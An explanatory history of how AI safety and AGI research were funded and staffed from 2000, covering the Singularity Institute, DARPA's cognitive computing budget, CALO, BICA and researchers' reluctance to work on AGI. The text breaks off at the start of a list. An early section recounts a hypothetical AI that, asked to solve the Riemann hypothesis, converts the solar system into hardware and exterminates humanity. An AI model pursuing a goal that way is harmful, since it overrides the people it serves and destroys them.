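# Funding and careers in AI safety since 2000: why money and posts were scarce, and what changed

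## What was AI safety work in 2000, and how does research of this kind get paid for?

AI safety is research that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Around 2000 a handful of people worked on it, and hardly any of them earned a salary from it. By the 2020s it had become an occupation with its own funders, employers and training programmes. Research aimed at building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to learn and solve problems across many domains, was also short of money in 2000. But its backers were mostly different people with different reasons, and the two fields only partly overlapped.

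### Narrow AI, AGI and AI safety

Most AI systems in 2000 were built for a single task or domain, such as recognising speech or configuring computer orders. According to the AGI researcher Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the field's founders set out to make thinking machines, but the mainstream turned to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. The few researchers who kept the original aim needed a new name for it. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2001 and published it in 2006, and a small research community grew up under that name. Wang writes that many of its members regard AGI as simply the original AI under a new name. Wang and Goertzel used "general" to mean that a system could come to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper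 experience", not that it would already know everything. The term is slightly anachronistic for the year 2000, but there is no better one.

The few people concerned with safety at the time mostly spoke of Friendly AI, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and used it to mean that they act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. The problem was hard because a solution could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which a self-improving AI would outgrow. A cautious designer also had to assume that nobody could constrain such a system by force. Safety therefore depended on the AI's goals, and Friendly AI came to mean a self-improving AI whose goals stay good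 for people.

Yudkowsky took up a sceptic's example, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. He replied that everyone in the audience sees at once that this is unfriendly. The open research question was whether designers could give an AI a full understanding of the judgement people use to see this. If they could, they might not need to compromise on the design.

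Risks of this size are called existential risks because they threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term covers engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts as well as AI.

People with this worry often meant to build the machine themselves. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how to reach smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it can decide what to do next. The new Singularity Institute obtained charitable status in spring 2001. Yudkowsky's notice, published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave the long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. The institute was also just beginning to persuade other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI. Its reasoning was coherent, because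 if the first self-improving AI would soon outstrip everything else, its designers would determine the outcome, and the surest way to a good outcome was to be those designers. Ten years later, the institute's strategic plan stated a milder aim, to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which did not commit anyone to building it.

A potential donor to early AI safety work in 2001 had to accept that AGI was possible, that it was dangerous, and that a very small charity could make a safe one. Anyone who doubted any of these had reason enough to give nothing.

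### Five ways to pay a researcher

A researcher's salary can come from a university post, a project grant, a government contract, donations to a charity or investment in a company. AI was itself a new subject in the 1950s. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American public support for computing, records many of the deals AI researchers made to fund their work.

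A university pays for teaching and publications, and members of established disciplines decide which publications count. People working on a new subject therefore tend to start out in posts in an older one. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of AI, were assistant professors of mathematics when they set up the Artificial Intelligence Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957. The director of a military-funded electronics laboratory there verbally agreed to give them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In exchange, they agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's mathematics students. This kind of arrangement works as long as the researchers' papers also pass as mathematics. Friendly AI had no journal or department. The Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length document, itself, and an appointments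 committee has little reason to credit work published that way.

With a project grant, the applicant proposes a piece of work, specialists in the field rate it, and the funder pays for a fixed term. The raters look for a sound plan and a track record, which presumes that specialists exist and that the applicant has already done something they respect. A newcomer can try to rely on someone else's reputation. In 1955 McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer meeting on machine intelligence at Dartmouth. The foundation's officers were sceptical and pressed for a wider range of participants before they granted $7,500. The National Research Council judged that McCarthy would not have held their attention without Claude Shannon, the main creator of information theory, as a fellow applicant. Foundation officers made that decision rather than a panel of peers, but a panel looks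 for much the same thing. The endorsements at the front of *Creating Friendly AI* came from Goertzel, then chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, and the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler, and neither name was likely to help an applicant much with a committee of computer scientists.

Government contracts usually pay for a specified result, but early AI research was a lucky exception. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, notes that the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) backed well-connected groups without formal competitive review or specific deliverables. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, and the terms later tightened. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding, and its advisers proposed that a system should recognise 1,000 words spoken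 in a quiet room by a limited number of people. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully worked out the tests at the start, some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the planned second phase never happened. If people could disagree about how to count recognised words, a contract for safety was hard even to draft, because the deliverable would have been good behaviour by a machine that did not exist.

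Donors to a charity need not ask for credentials or a deliverable. They want to see good done, and American donors also get a tax deduction, which the Singularity Institute could offer from 2001 on gifts by cheque, credit card or PayPal. Small gifts often arrive as unrestricted funding, which an organisation may spend on whatever it judges best, and this suits exploratory work. But donors to Friendly AI had no measure of success to check, such as the number of children reached by a vaccination campaign. They could ask only whether the arguments were sound, and few people were able to judge that. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that several people had asked about the value of a gift to the institute, which was by then ten years old. The post's writer had learned about the issue from two blogs and from speaking with the institute's president.

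An investor buys part of a company and wants a profit, preferably soon. James and Janet Baker worked on recognizing continuous speech from the 1970s. They left IBM in 1979, impatient with its reluctance to sell simpler systems, and joined a subsidiary of Exxon, which quit the business less than three years later. In 1982 they founded their own company, Dragon Systems, and funded it with custom projects, government contracts and products that used an older, easier technique. Their program for general continuous dictation went on sale in 1997, after the disk-drive maker Seagate had bought a quarter of the stock. Even this narrow problem, with obvious customers, took the company fifteen years. An AGI company could not promise investors a date or a first product. AI safety had nothing to sell, since preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing.

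### The AI winters

Funders also remembered earlier promises about intelligent machines that had not been kept. Colin Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes an AI winter as "a period of decline, pessimism, and low funding". The best-known document of the 1970s is the *Lighthill Report* (1973), in which the applied mathematician James Lighthill assessed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council was the main funder of British university science and wanted help deciding on requests for AI money. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but saw little case for the robot-building research that was supposed to join the two into one science of intelligence. He argued that general methods fail because the number of combinations a program may have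 to consider grows explosively with the size of its knowledge base, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. Programs did well only when their programmers had put in detailed knowledge of one domain. He also reported that respected scientists were writing to him in 1972 predicting machines that would exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he advised comparing such forecasts with the record of earlier ones. British academic confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade. The effect elsewhere is disputed. The National Research Council links the report to a shift of DARPA money away from robotics and undirected research, but cites one leading researcher who held that it did not affect the United States. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, doubts that the 1970s were a winter, since the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Most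 likely, money without conditions shrank at a few famous laboratories while the field as a whole expanded.

Nobody disputes the slump in AI that began in the late 1980s. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme, and promised a self-driving army vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a battle management system. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Drew McDermott of Yale, who warned in 1984 that if the promises failed, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money towards numerical supercomputing. Companies that had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken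 from human specialists, found that they had to hire new specialists to maintain them, and the market shrank. The DARPA budget that paid for basic AI research, among other computing work, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in the same magazine, dates the low point of attendance at AI conferences to about 1999. Some groups carried on under other names, as McDermott had foreseen, and those who kept the old name promised less. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, observed that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". Anyone who asked in 2000 for money to make human-level machines safe had to argue that such machines were coming, a forecast that AI researchers had learned not to make.

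### Bodies and people, by date

- 1962: ARPA, the later DARPA, opens its Information Processing Techniques Office. From then until the 1990s the agency supplies most of the money for American AI research.
- 2000: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.
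- 2005: The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. It closes in 2024.
- 2006: About 40 researchers attend the first AGI workshop. Their own conferences follow from 2008 and a journal in 2009.
- 2010: GiveWell publishes its first look at the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later grows out of GiveWell and becomes the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

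## How much government money was there for AGI research in the 2000s?

By the middle of the 2000s, DARPA was spending about $150 million a year on computers meant to learn, reason and cope with surprises. Most of this paid for office assistants, planning tools and robots for the armed forces. The programme closest to AGI had about $9.5 million for its first phase, and DARPA dropped it before anyone built a full system. None of the money was for AI safety. AGI researchers who complained of scarce funding were therefore right about their own field, even though the American government funded a good deal of related research.

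### DARPA's cognitive computing budget

DARPA opened a budget line called Cognitive Computing Systems in fiscal year 2005 and justified it to Congress every February in a document of the same name. DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2005) put the first year's budget at $149.8 million and planned an increase to $309 million by 2011. Parts of these documents read like a proposal for AGI research. For example, DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2006) promised machines that would respond intelligently to things they had never encountered, "systems that know what they are doing".

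Congress was less keen. It cut $37 million from the line for 2006, and DARPA lowered its plans for 2007 from $241 million to $220 million. The House of Representatives approved the whole request, but the Senate Appropriations Committee approved only $149 million, according to *Senate Appropriators Target Cognitive Computing, IT Research Again* by the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents American computer science departments and laboratories. The committee's proposal would have removed $60 million of the $63 million that DARPA had requested for an item called Integrated Cognitive Systems.

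CRA warned that the loss of funding would affect more than 20 universities and research institutions. It defended the programme on military grounds, saying that the research would reduce American casualties and that related software was already helping officers coordinate battle plans in Iraq. It also pointed out that DARPA had been moving away from fundamental research at universities and that this programme was one of the exceptions. CRA did not argue that general intelligence was worth having for its own sake, which would probably not have persuaded senators voting on a wartime defence bill.

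CRA's *Compromise Reached on FY 07 Defense Approps; Cognitive Computing Suffers Cut* (2006) reported that House and Senate negotiators had halved the cut to Integrated Cognitive Systems. DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2007) listed the budget line at $180.0 million after all of Congress's changes. DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2008) gives the 2007 figure as $165.4 million, because a rescission had removed another $10 million and a transfer to small-business research had taken $4.6 million.

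| Stage of the 2007 budget | Whole line | Integrated Cognitive Systems |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's request, February 2006 | $220.1 million | $63.0 million |
| Senate committee, summer 2006 | $149 million | about $3 million |
| After Congress's final vote | $180.0 million | $33.0 million |
| Final figure, February 2008 | $165.4 million | $39.2 million |

The last figure in the right-hand column is higher than the one above it, so DARPA apparently moved money to this item from elsewhere in the line. The whole line grew by about 4 percent from 2006 to 2007, while DARPA had requested 35 percent.

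The planned doubling never happened. DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2010) lists $122.8 million for 2009 and a request of $90.1 million for 2011. The request was less than a third of what the agency had foreseen in 2005. Some of that decline is bookkeeping, since DARPA moved technology to a different budget line as it neared military use.

Even $165.4 million overstates what DARPA spent on anything like AGI. The budget line also paid for networks that repair themselves after a cyber-attack and for robot vehicles that learn to cross rough ground. One programme, funded at $15.7 million in 2007, produced software that could learn to plan medical evacuations after a human expert had demonstrated the task once. This was impressive machine learning for its time, but the task was narrow.

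### CALO

Integrated Cognitive Systems was in practice a single programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), whose largest part was a software assistant called CALO. DARPA (2003) announced $22 million for the first phase of a five-year contract with SRI International, a research institute in California. SRI shared the money with 20 subcontractors, including MIT, Stanford and Yale. Carnegie Mellon University received another $7 million for a sister project to help busy managers with email, meetings and quarterly reports. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, PAL cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI's *Siri* calls it the largest known AI project in American history, though DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s was much larger.

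MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) describes what CALO could do after four years of work. It analyzed a user's email to learn which people and projects mattered, and ranked new information accordingly. It transcribed meetings, using information about the participants and their slang, and turned the transcripts into to-do lists and appointments. A user could also teach it routine jobs such as buying books online or finding a bed-and-breakfast that met certain criteria.

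The hard part was getting all this to work together. CALO contained many learning components, each drawing uncertain conclusions from noisy data, and it needed one consistent body of information to act on. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington worked on an engine that combined logic with probability for this purpose. He called the project "insanely ambitious" and thought the research would be worthwhile even if CALO failed.

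AGI researchers also wanted systems that combined many abilities, learned on the job and took advice in ordinary language, so some of the work was useful to them. But CALO learned within a domain that its designers had chosen and built specialised parts for. It could learn that one correspondent mattered more than another, but could not go on to study chemistry, as an AGI should. SRI made a light version of CALO for Microsoft Outlook and PowerPoint, DARPA began to adapt the technology for military command systems, and in 2007 SRI spun off the company Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

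DARPA's 2008 plans for PAL included one element that faintly resembled safety research. It was a way to translate a user's guidance into precise machine language, so that someone could verify that the system was following the user's "purpose and intent". Friendly AI raised a similar question about machines far more capable than their users, but for PAL, an assistant that sorted email, it was an ordinary engineering problem.

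### BICA

DARPA's closest program to AGI research was Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies its kinds of memory, perception and reasoning and how they interact. DARPA wanted architectures based on recent neuroscience and psychology. The call for proposals survives as a quotation in Goertzel's *Re: DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program* (2005), a message to a mailing list. In the call, DARPA conceded that AI had fallen short of its "grand vision of integrated, versatile, intelligent systems" and set the ultimate goal of creating computer models that could approach human performance in a wide range of situations.

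People inside the programme disagreed about its goal. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado, who led one of the teams, said the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". David Gunning, who managed BICA at DARPA, said in the same article that he wanted software that was highly skilled at specific applications and could carry knowledge over to similar situations, not general systems that think like humans. The call for proposals reads more like O'Reilly's version, but Gunning had the budget.

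The first phase began in October 2005 and paid for designs. DARPA gave one of the contracts to Kenneth DeJong and colleagues at George Mason University. Their final report, *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (DeJong, Samsonovich and Ascoli, 2008), specifies a system that represents its experiences as belonging to a self. Its working memory holds several "mental states" at once, with labels such as "I-Now" and "I-Next", and it stores old ones as memories of past episodes. The team programmed a prototype of the core components, including an agent that offers a character called Boss a ride in its vehicle, and proposed tests of memory, self-awareness and social understanding. The last chapter describes how the design would fit into a larger system in the second phase.

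DARPA did not go ahead with the second phase of BICA. Coughlin (2007), in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*, first reported this in the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, on 15 March 2007. According to Coughlin, DARPA had earmarked about $9.5 million for the first phase, and the second would have spent $50 million to $100 million over five years building and testing brain-like software. Gunning confirmed by email that "DARPA has decided to not pursue BICA phase 2". Several of the researchers had heard only rumours.

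Both sums seem to rest on this one newspaper story. *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007), a blog post from the following day, repeats them and credits the Star-Ledger. They are still plausible. BICA shared a budget item, Foundational Learning Technology, with two other programmes. That item came to $22.3 million in 2006, enough to include a first phase of the reported size. The larger sum was only planned, so it should not count as money that AGI research had and lost.

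DARPA seems to have cancelled BICA by its own choice, although the news came a few months after Congress made its cuts for 2007. Budget documents show that those cuts fell heavily on the item that paid for CALO, while the item that contained BICA kept the full $33.1 million that DARPA had requested. Still, two years of trouble in the Senate may have made a speculative programme look less attractive. The agency's spokeswoman cited "changing priorities" and told Coughlin that DARPA reviewed its programmes every 18 months. O'Reilly admitted that progress would have been hard to measure. General intelligence was much harder to score than the speech recognition of the 1970s. One idea had been to train the software on a video game, give it a different game and grade the results.

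In August 2007, five months after Gunning had said that BICA's second phase would not happen, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* described it as "now under way", with DARPA seeking proposals. The article probably relied on an outdated web page. Coughlin had noticed in March that DARPA's site was still inviting proposals for the second phase, and the article draws on programme documents and cites no official who confirmed that the phase had started. Some work was also still going on under the George Mason contract, which ran until August 2007. DARPA's budget document of February 2007 supports Coughlin's account. It lists what BICA had done but gives no plans for it, while the programmes next to it have long lists of plans. Gunning's email is the best evidence, and it is enough to conclude that the second phase did not happen.

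### Goertzel's rejected proposals

Ben Goertzel applied for BICA money on behalf of Novamente, a company developing an AGI design of the same name. In August 2005 Goertzel told the mailing list that DARPA had rejected the application with "zero explanation". At the same time, another federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had rejected a second proposal for Novamente, although its reviewers had given it near-maximum marks in every category. Goertzel had won many government grants and contracts, some of them recently, but always for narrow AI such as bioinformatics or language processing. Goertzel concluded that agencies award such money as much for political reasons as for scientific ones.

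The agencies funded Goertzel's narrow-AI proposals, so they cannot have rejected his AGI proposals because they had something against him or thought his company incompetent. They were not necessarily prejudiced against AGI either, since reviewers could reasonably have thought that his bioinformatics was sound and that Novamente would not work.

The reviewers may have had good reasons for their decision. BICA was meant to fund architectures rooted in neurobiology and psychology, and Goertzel did not say how well Novamente matched that description. The winners included teams from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan, and some were extending models they had been developing for years. O'Reilly's group had spent 15 years on computer models of particular brain areas, one of which recognised 100 everyday objects. Near-maximum marks from NIST are also weaker evidence than they sound,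 because an agency that can fund only a few proposals has to reject excellent ones, and its final choice may depend on what else it wants to support.

Goertzel conceded much of this. There was so little money for AGI that any call for proposals attracted many applicants. A design for a whole mind was hard to judge from a short application, and overworked reviewers were unlikely to read the background papers. Goertzel also admitted that the average quality of AGI work was "not very high". A sensible reviewer who knew that and had an hour to spend would favour applicants with a laboratory and a publication record. Nobody can tell from the applicant's account alone whether a reviewer did this or favoured the well-connected.

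University researchers with similar ambitions did get military money, and some still had it much later. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 active AGI projects from publications, websites and company databases. Only nine had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research and sometimes for tactical applications, and the survey found no major military effort to build AGI for strategic advantage. The funding was concentrated among academic projects that pursued knowledge for its own sake and did no safety work, many of which had money from agencies such as DARPA. The survey relied on what projects had published, mainly in English, so it would have missed anything secret. About half the projects it found belonged to private companies. It is indirect evidence about 2005, but it fits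 the pattern of the BICA awards, in which a university post made military funding much easier to get.

### Was money the bottleneck?

AGI researchers themselves did not expect miracles from a large budget. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed people at AGI-09, the field's 2009 conference, and found them sceptical about the effect of massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches. (The first of the two Goertzels is Ben, who four years earlier had called progress on Novamente unpleasantly slow at its current level of funding.)

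AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that studies forecasts about AI, covers 21 respondents. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and six led research at independent or information technology organisations. The rest were two corporate researchers, a nonprofit administrator and a patent attorney. They estimated when AI would pass a third-grade school test, pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's), do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceed human abilities. They then answered the same questions assuming $100 billion in extra funding. The median respondent gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040, and the extra money changed the forecasts by only a few years.

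This survey is weak evidence. Because of a typing error, some respondents read $1 billion where others read $100 billion. People who attend an AGI conference are also likely to be unusually optimistic, and if they already expect success within a few decades, there is less time for money to save. Above all, the survey asked about the wrong amount. The practical question in the 2000s was whether a researcher could get funding for a salary and two programmers, and someone can doubt that $100 billion would produce a breakthrough but still be quite sure that $200,000 would help.

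The survey's respondents also estimated how likely a very bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. They reached no consensus, so their answers do not suggest that worry about the military made researchers generally reluctant to take DARPA's money.

A Canadian programme from the same years achieved a lot with little money. In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to support work on artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. Most computer scientists then thought little of the idea. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) quotes the proposal's aim of building machines "capable of learning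 in ways similar to humans", which is close to what BICA's researchers wanted. CIFAR, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from governments, gave the programme about $10 million over ten years. DARPA had set aside nearly as much for BICA's first phase alone, and in 2007 it spent that amount roughly every three weeks through its cognitive computing budget line.

Hinton led the programme for a decade. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng were early members, and in 2005 the group started a week-long summer school in Toronto with 28 students, which has since trained more than 2,700 people. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind most of the AI that followed. The programme had more time than BICA, which was cancelled after a year because its progress was hard to measure. Its leading members already had university posts, so CIFAR's money could go towards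 bringing them together and training students. AGI researchers outside the universities needed funding for their salaries too, so a million dollars a year would not have gone nearly as far for them.

The comparison makes small grants look too effective, because people remember CIFAR's neural network programme for having worked. In 2004 a funder with $10 million could have made an equally good case for half a dozen other unfashionable approaches to machine intelligence, including Novamente, and had no reliable way to tell which would succeed.

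## Why did AI researchers keep away from AGI?

Some AI researchers kept away from AGI to protect their reputations, some because narrower work brought results and money sooner, and some because they thought it a bad research problem. These motives are hard to tell apart, since scientists tend to look down on work they expect to fail. Most of the evidence about reputation also comes from people who wanted more AGI research and who had an interest in blaming timidity rather than honest doubt.

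### Reputation

The best-known complaint comes from Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who had spent fifty years in AI, in his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). He thought that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He heard colleagues say that people used to criticise AI for its "flossiness", and that the field should not risk its good name now that it had made solid progress. He thought this had led researchers to turn away from "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence, and towards "weak AI", which helps people think.

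The complaint seems to have first appeared in a web version of the book dated September 2009. Cambridge University Press put the chapter, *Speed Bumps*, online in 2013, and Nick Bostrom quoted it in *Superintelligence* (2014), so it is easy to date the complaint too late. In that passage, which Ciro Santilli reproduces on a personal website, Bostrom adds that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston had voiced similar feelings. All of them had made their names decades earlier, so they could remember a bolder field, but they also had much less to lose than a colleague looking for a first job.

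AI researchers had reason to be sensitive about their field's reputation. In January 1981 Nilsson wrote to several leading computer scientists asking what they thought of AI. The engineer John Pierce replied that he believed he had coined the slogan "Artificial intelligence is real stupidity". Edsger Dijkstra, known for his work on algorithms and programming, dismissed the comparison of people to symbol-manipulating machines as medieval thinking. Donald Knuth was kinder, but observed that AI had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". According to Nilsson, many computer scientists regarded AI as a fringe activity that housed charlatans. Researchers who worked on AGI, the field's most ambitious branch, could expect an even worse reputation.

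Nilsson had also received such a warning himself. When he interviewed for a job at SRI in 1961, a researcher there advised him against joining the work on neural networks because it was "premature" and could damage his reputation. The risk to his reputation probably depended on the scientific judgment that the work was premature. That judgment was not foolish, since neural networks took about fifty years to become the basis of most modern AI.

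The main evidence about AGI in particular comes from Ben Goertzel, whom Luke Muehlhauser interviewed in October 2013 for *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Goertzel said the first AGI workshop, in 2006, made him realise that many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" but were ashamed to admit it to their peers. They even had research projects that they did not discuss openly "because of the reputation risk".

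This is the best evidence that reputation mattered in its own right, because someone with a secret AGI project evidently does not think AGI is a waste of time. It is weak evidence of how many such people there were. Goertzel had recruited the speakers from his own circle, which he described as fairly small, and about 40 people attended the workshop. The main American society for AI researchers had between 4,000 and 5,000 members in the mid-1990s, so even if all 40 had been hiding an interest in AGI, they would have equalled about one percent of a group that size.

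### Incentives

Researchers could also prefer better-paid work without being ashamed of AGI. Nilsson had described the drift away from general intelligence several times before 2009, and he did not always give respectability as a reason. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he wrote that AI had shifted from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" with specialised skills. In *Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of a talk from about 2006, he compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The climbers had developed such powerful gear that many of them "detoured into green valleys" and used it on problems in biology, business and defence.

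People who took this detour may have had practical reasons rather than been timid. A method that finds patterns in genetic data can be tested within months, and biologists will want to use it, whereas it may take decades to find out whether a method has contributed to general intelligence. In the 1995 article, Nilsson had predicted that AI was about to turn back towards general, humanlike competence. In his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he listed eight fields that were using AI's tools, from genomics to geology, then noted that little work was being done towards human-level AI and asked why.

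AI researchers kept away from AGI partly because of money. According to Nilsson's history, during the AI winter companies and government agencies stopped looking to AI specifically and instead paid for better databases, user interfaces, networks and data mining. AI researchers contributed components to these systems and "began to be satisfied with adding bits of intelligence here and there".

The field's own standards also discouraged work on AGI. Frederick Hayes-Roth (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence: What Works and What Doesn't?*, wrote that a field "ought to be able to demonstrate incremental progress", though not every day or every week. He thought his values were typical of people in the field and of those who "patronize the field (in both senses)". Selman, Brooks and colleagues (1996), in *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, written for a panel at the main American AI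 conference, looked for concrete problems that were ambitious but "not so open-ended". These demands are sensible, and neither mentions AGI. But a researcher with a design for a whole mind would have struggled to meet them, because a partly built one may not do anything that a reviewer can measure.

Nilsson sat on that panel, and in the same year he proposed a concrete but general challenge. He wanted a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Since its builders could not foresee every task, it would have to learn some on the job. Stanford's STAIR project later took up the challenge.

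In 2005 he went further and proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. A program passes if it can do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do, and researchers can track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. His 2008 lecture gave examples, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor, from an official list of more than 1,500 jobs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) called the test even more demanding than one of Goertzel's, in which a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

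The employment test gave AGI researchers a number to report, but it would not have helped them much in 2005. The score would have stayed low for years, whatever progress they made on the underlying problem. It could also have risen without their work, since a thousand programs, each good at one job, would do as well as one program that had learned a thousand jobs.

The evidence that incentives shaped individual careers is weaker. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he took his doctorate in mathematics partly because computer science departments in the 1980s favoured narrow AI, which had little to do with what he wanted to build. He preferred to learn mathematics, read widely and prepare to work on general intelligence in his own way. His example shows only how one determined person avoided the pressure to work on narrow AI. There may have been many more students who wrote theses on narrow topics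 and gradually lost interest in general intelligence, but they would have left no record of that change.

Latanya Sweeney, who was outside the AGI community, surveyed leading AI textbooks for *That's AI?* (2003), a Carnegie Mellon University technical report, and classified 996 references. Of these, 987 were about getting computers to behave in mathematically ideal ways, although AI was most commonly expected to build machines that behave like humans. The count does not measure how much of the work was narrow, because it would presumably have put Marcus Hutter's AIXI, one of the best-known theories in AGI research, among the 987, as AIXI describes a mathematically ideal agent.

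### Scientific judgement

Many capable people thought that nobody knew how to build a general intelligence and that trying would waste time. Nilsson considered "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence" (1987), by the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, one of the most penetrating statements of this view. He thought so even though Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, oversaw cutbacks that ended one of Nilsson's own projects.

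Schwartz began with the brain's ability to organise disordered, fragmentary information into structures that can guide action. Computers were already far better than people at using information once it had been organised for them. If they could also organise it themselves, they could absorb and use the contents of all the world's libraries. AI researchers had been trying to write programs that could do this for thirty years, mostly with search methods, in which a program tries sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. These methods worked on very small problems or strictly limited subjects, but failed elsewhere because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences.

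Nilsson's figures show how quickly the search grows. If a program has 10 options at each step and the goal is 20 steps away, it must consider about 10²⁰ possibilities. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. If rules of thumb reduce the options from 10 to 4, about a trillion possibilities remain, and the same computer can check them in under 20 minutes. But if the goal is 40 steps away, the search takes about 38 million years even with the rules of thumb.

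Schwartz concluded that AI had only ever had "very limited success in particular areas", and that after each success researchers had fallen short of the larger aims it seemed to promise. He expected faster progress where researchers could apply ordinary mathematical methods to a well-defined problem, such as whether an object of known shape can get past a set of obstacles without hitting them. This was a scientific argument for narrow AI, not a concern about respectability. Schwartz still thought general intelligence was important. In 1987 he also wrote that if anyone created artificial intelligences, superintelligent ones might soon follow and bring about "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history".

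AI researchers replied that such calculations describe the worst case and that real problems are often easier. In 1996, Richard Korf of the University of California at Los Angeles and a co-author reported finding the shortest solutions to a set of 24-tile sliding puzzles, each with nearly 10²⁵ possible positions. This result answered the pessimists about search, but it depended on a better rule of thumb for estimating how far a puzzle was from being solved, so it was also the kind of specialised progress Schwartz had expected.

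Computers' lack of common sense was another obstacle. MYCIN, a medical expert system, once accepted that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test performed during pregnancy. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to give computers everyday knowledge, which his staff entered by hand. Lenat originally thought Cyc would need a couple of million general assertions, but he later told Nilsson the number was more like 200 million. A researcher who saw the estimate grow a hundredfold could reasonably decide that it was too early to work on AGI.

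Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, objected to the goal of human-level AI. They argued that it was in some ways too modest, since programs already outperformed people in many areas, and that AI no more needed to imitate people than aeroplanes needed to imitate birds. They also saw no shortage of human minds, since "we already have well-proven ways of making more of them". Nilsson answered that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, however many workers there were, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. His point about employers is strong. Hayes and Ford were surely right that AI need not copy people, but this leaves open whether a machine that could learn any job would be worth having.

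AGI researchers knew these arguments. Pei Wang and Goertzel responded to eight common objections in the introduction to the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, published in 2007. In substance, Wang lists them as follows:
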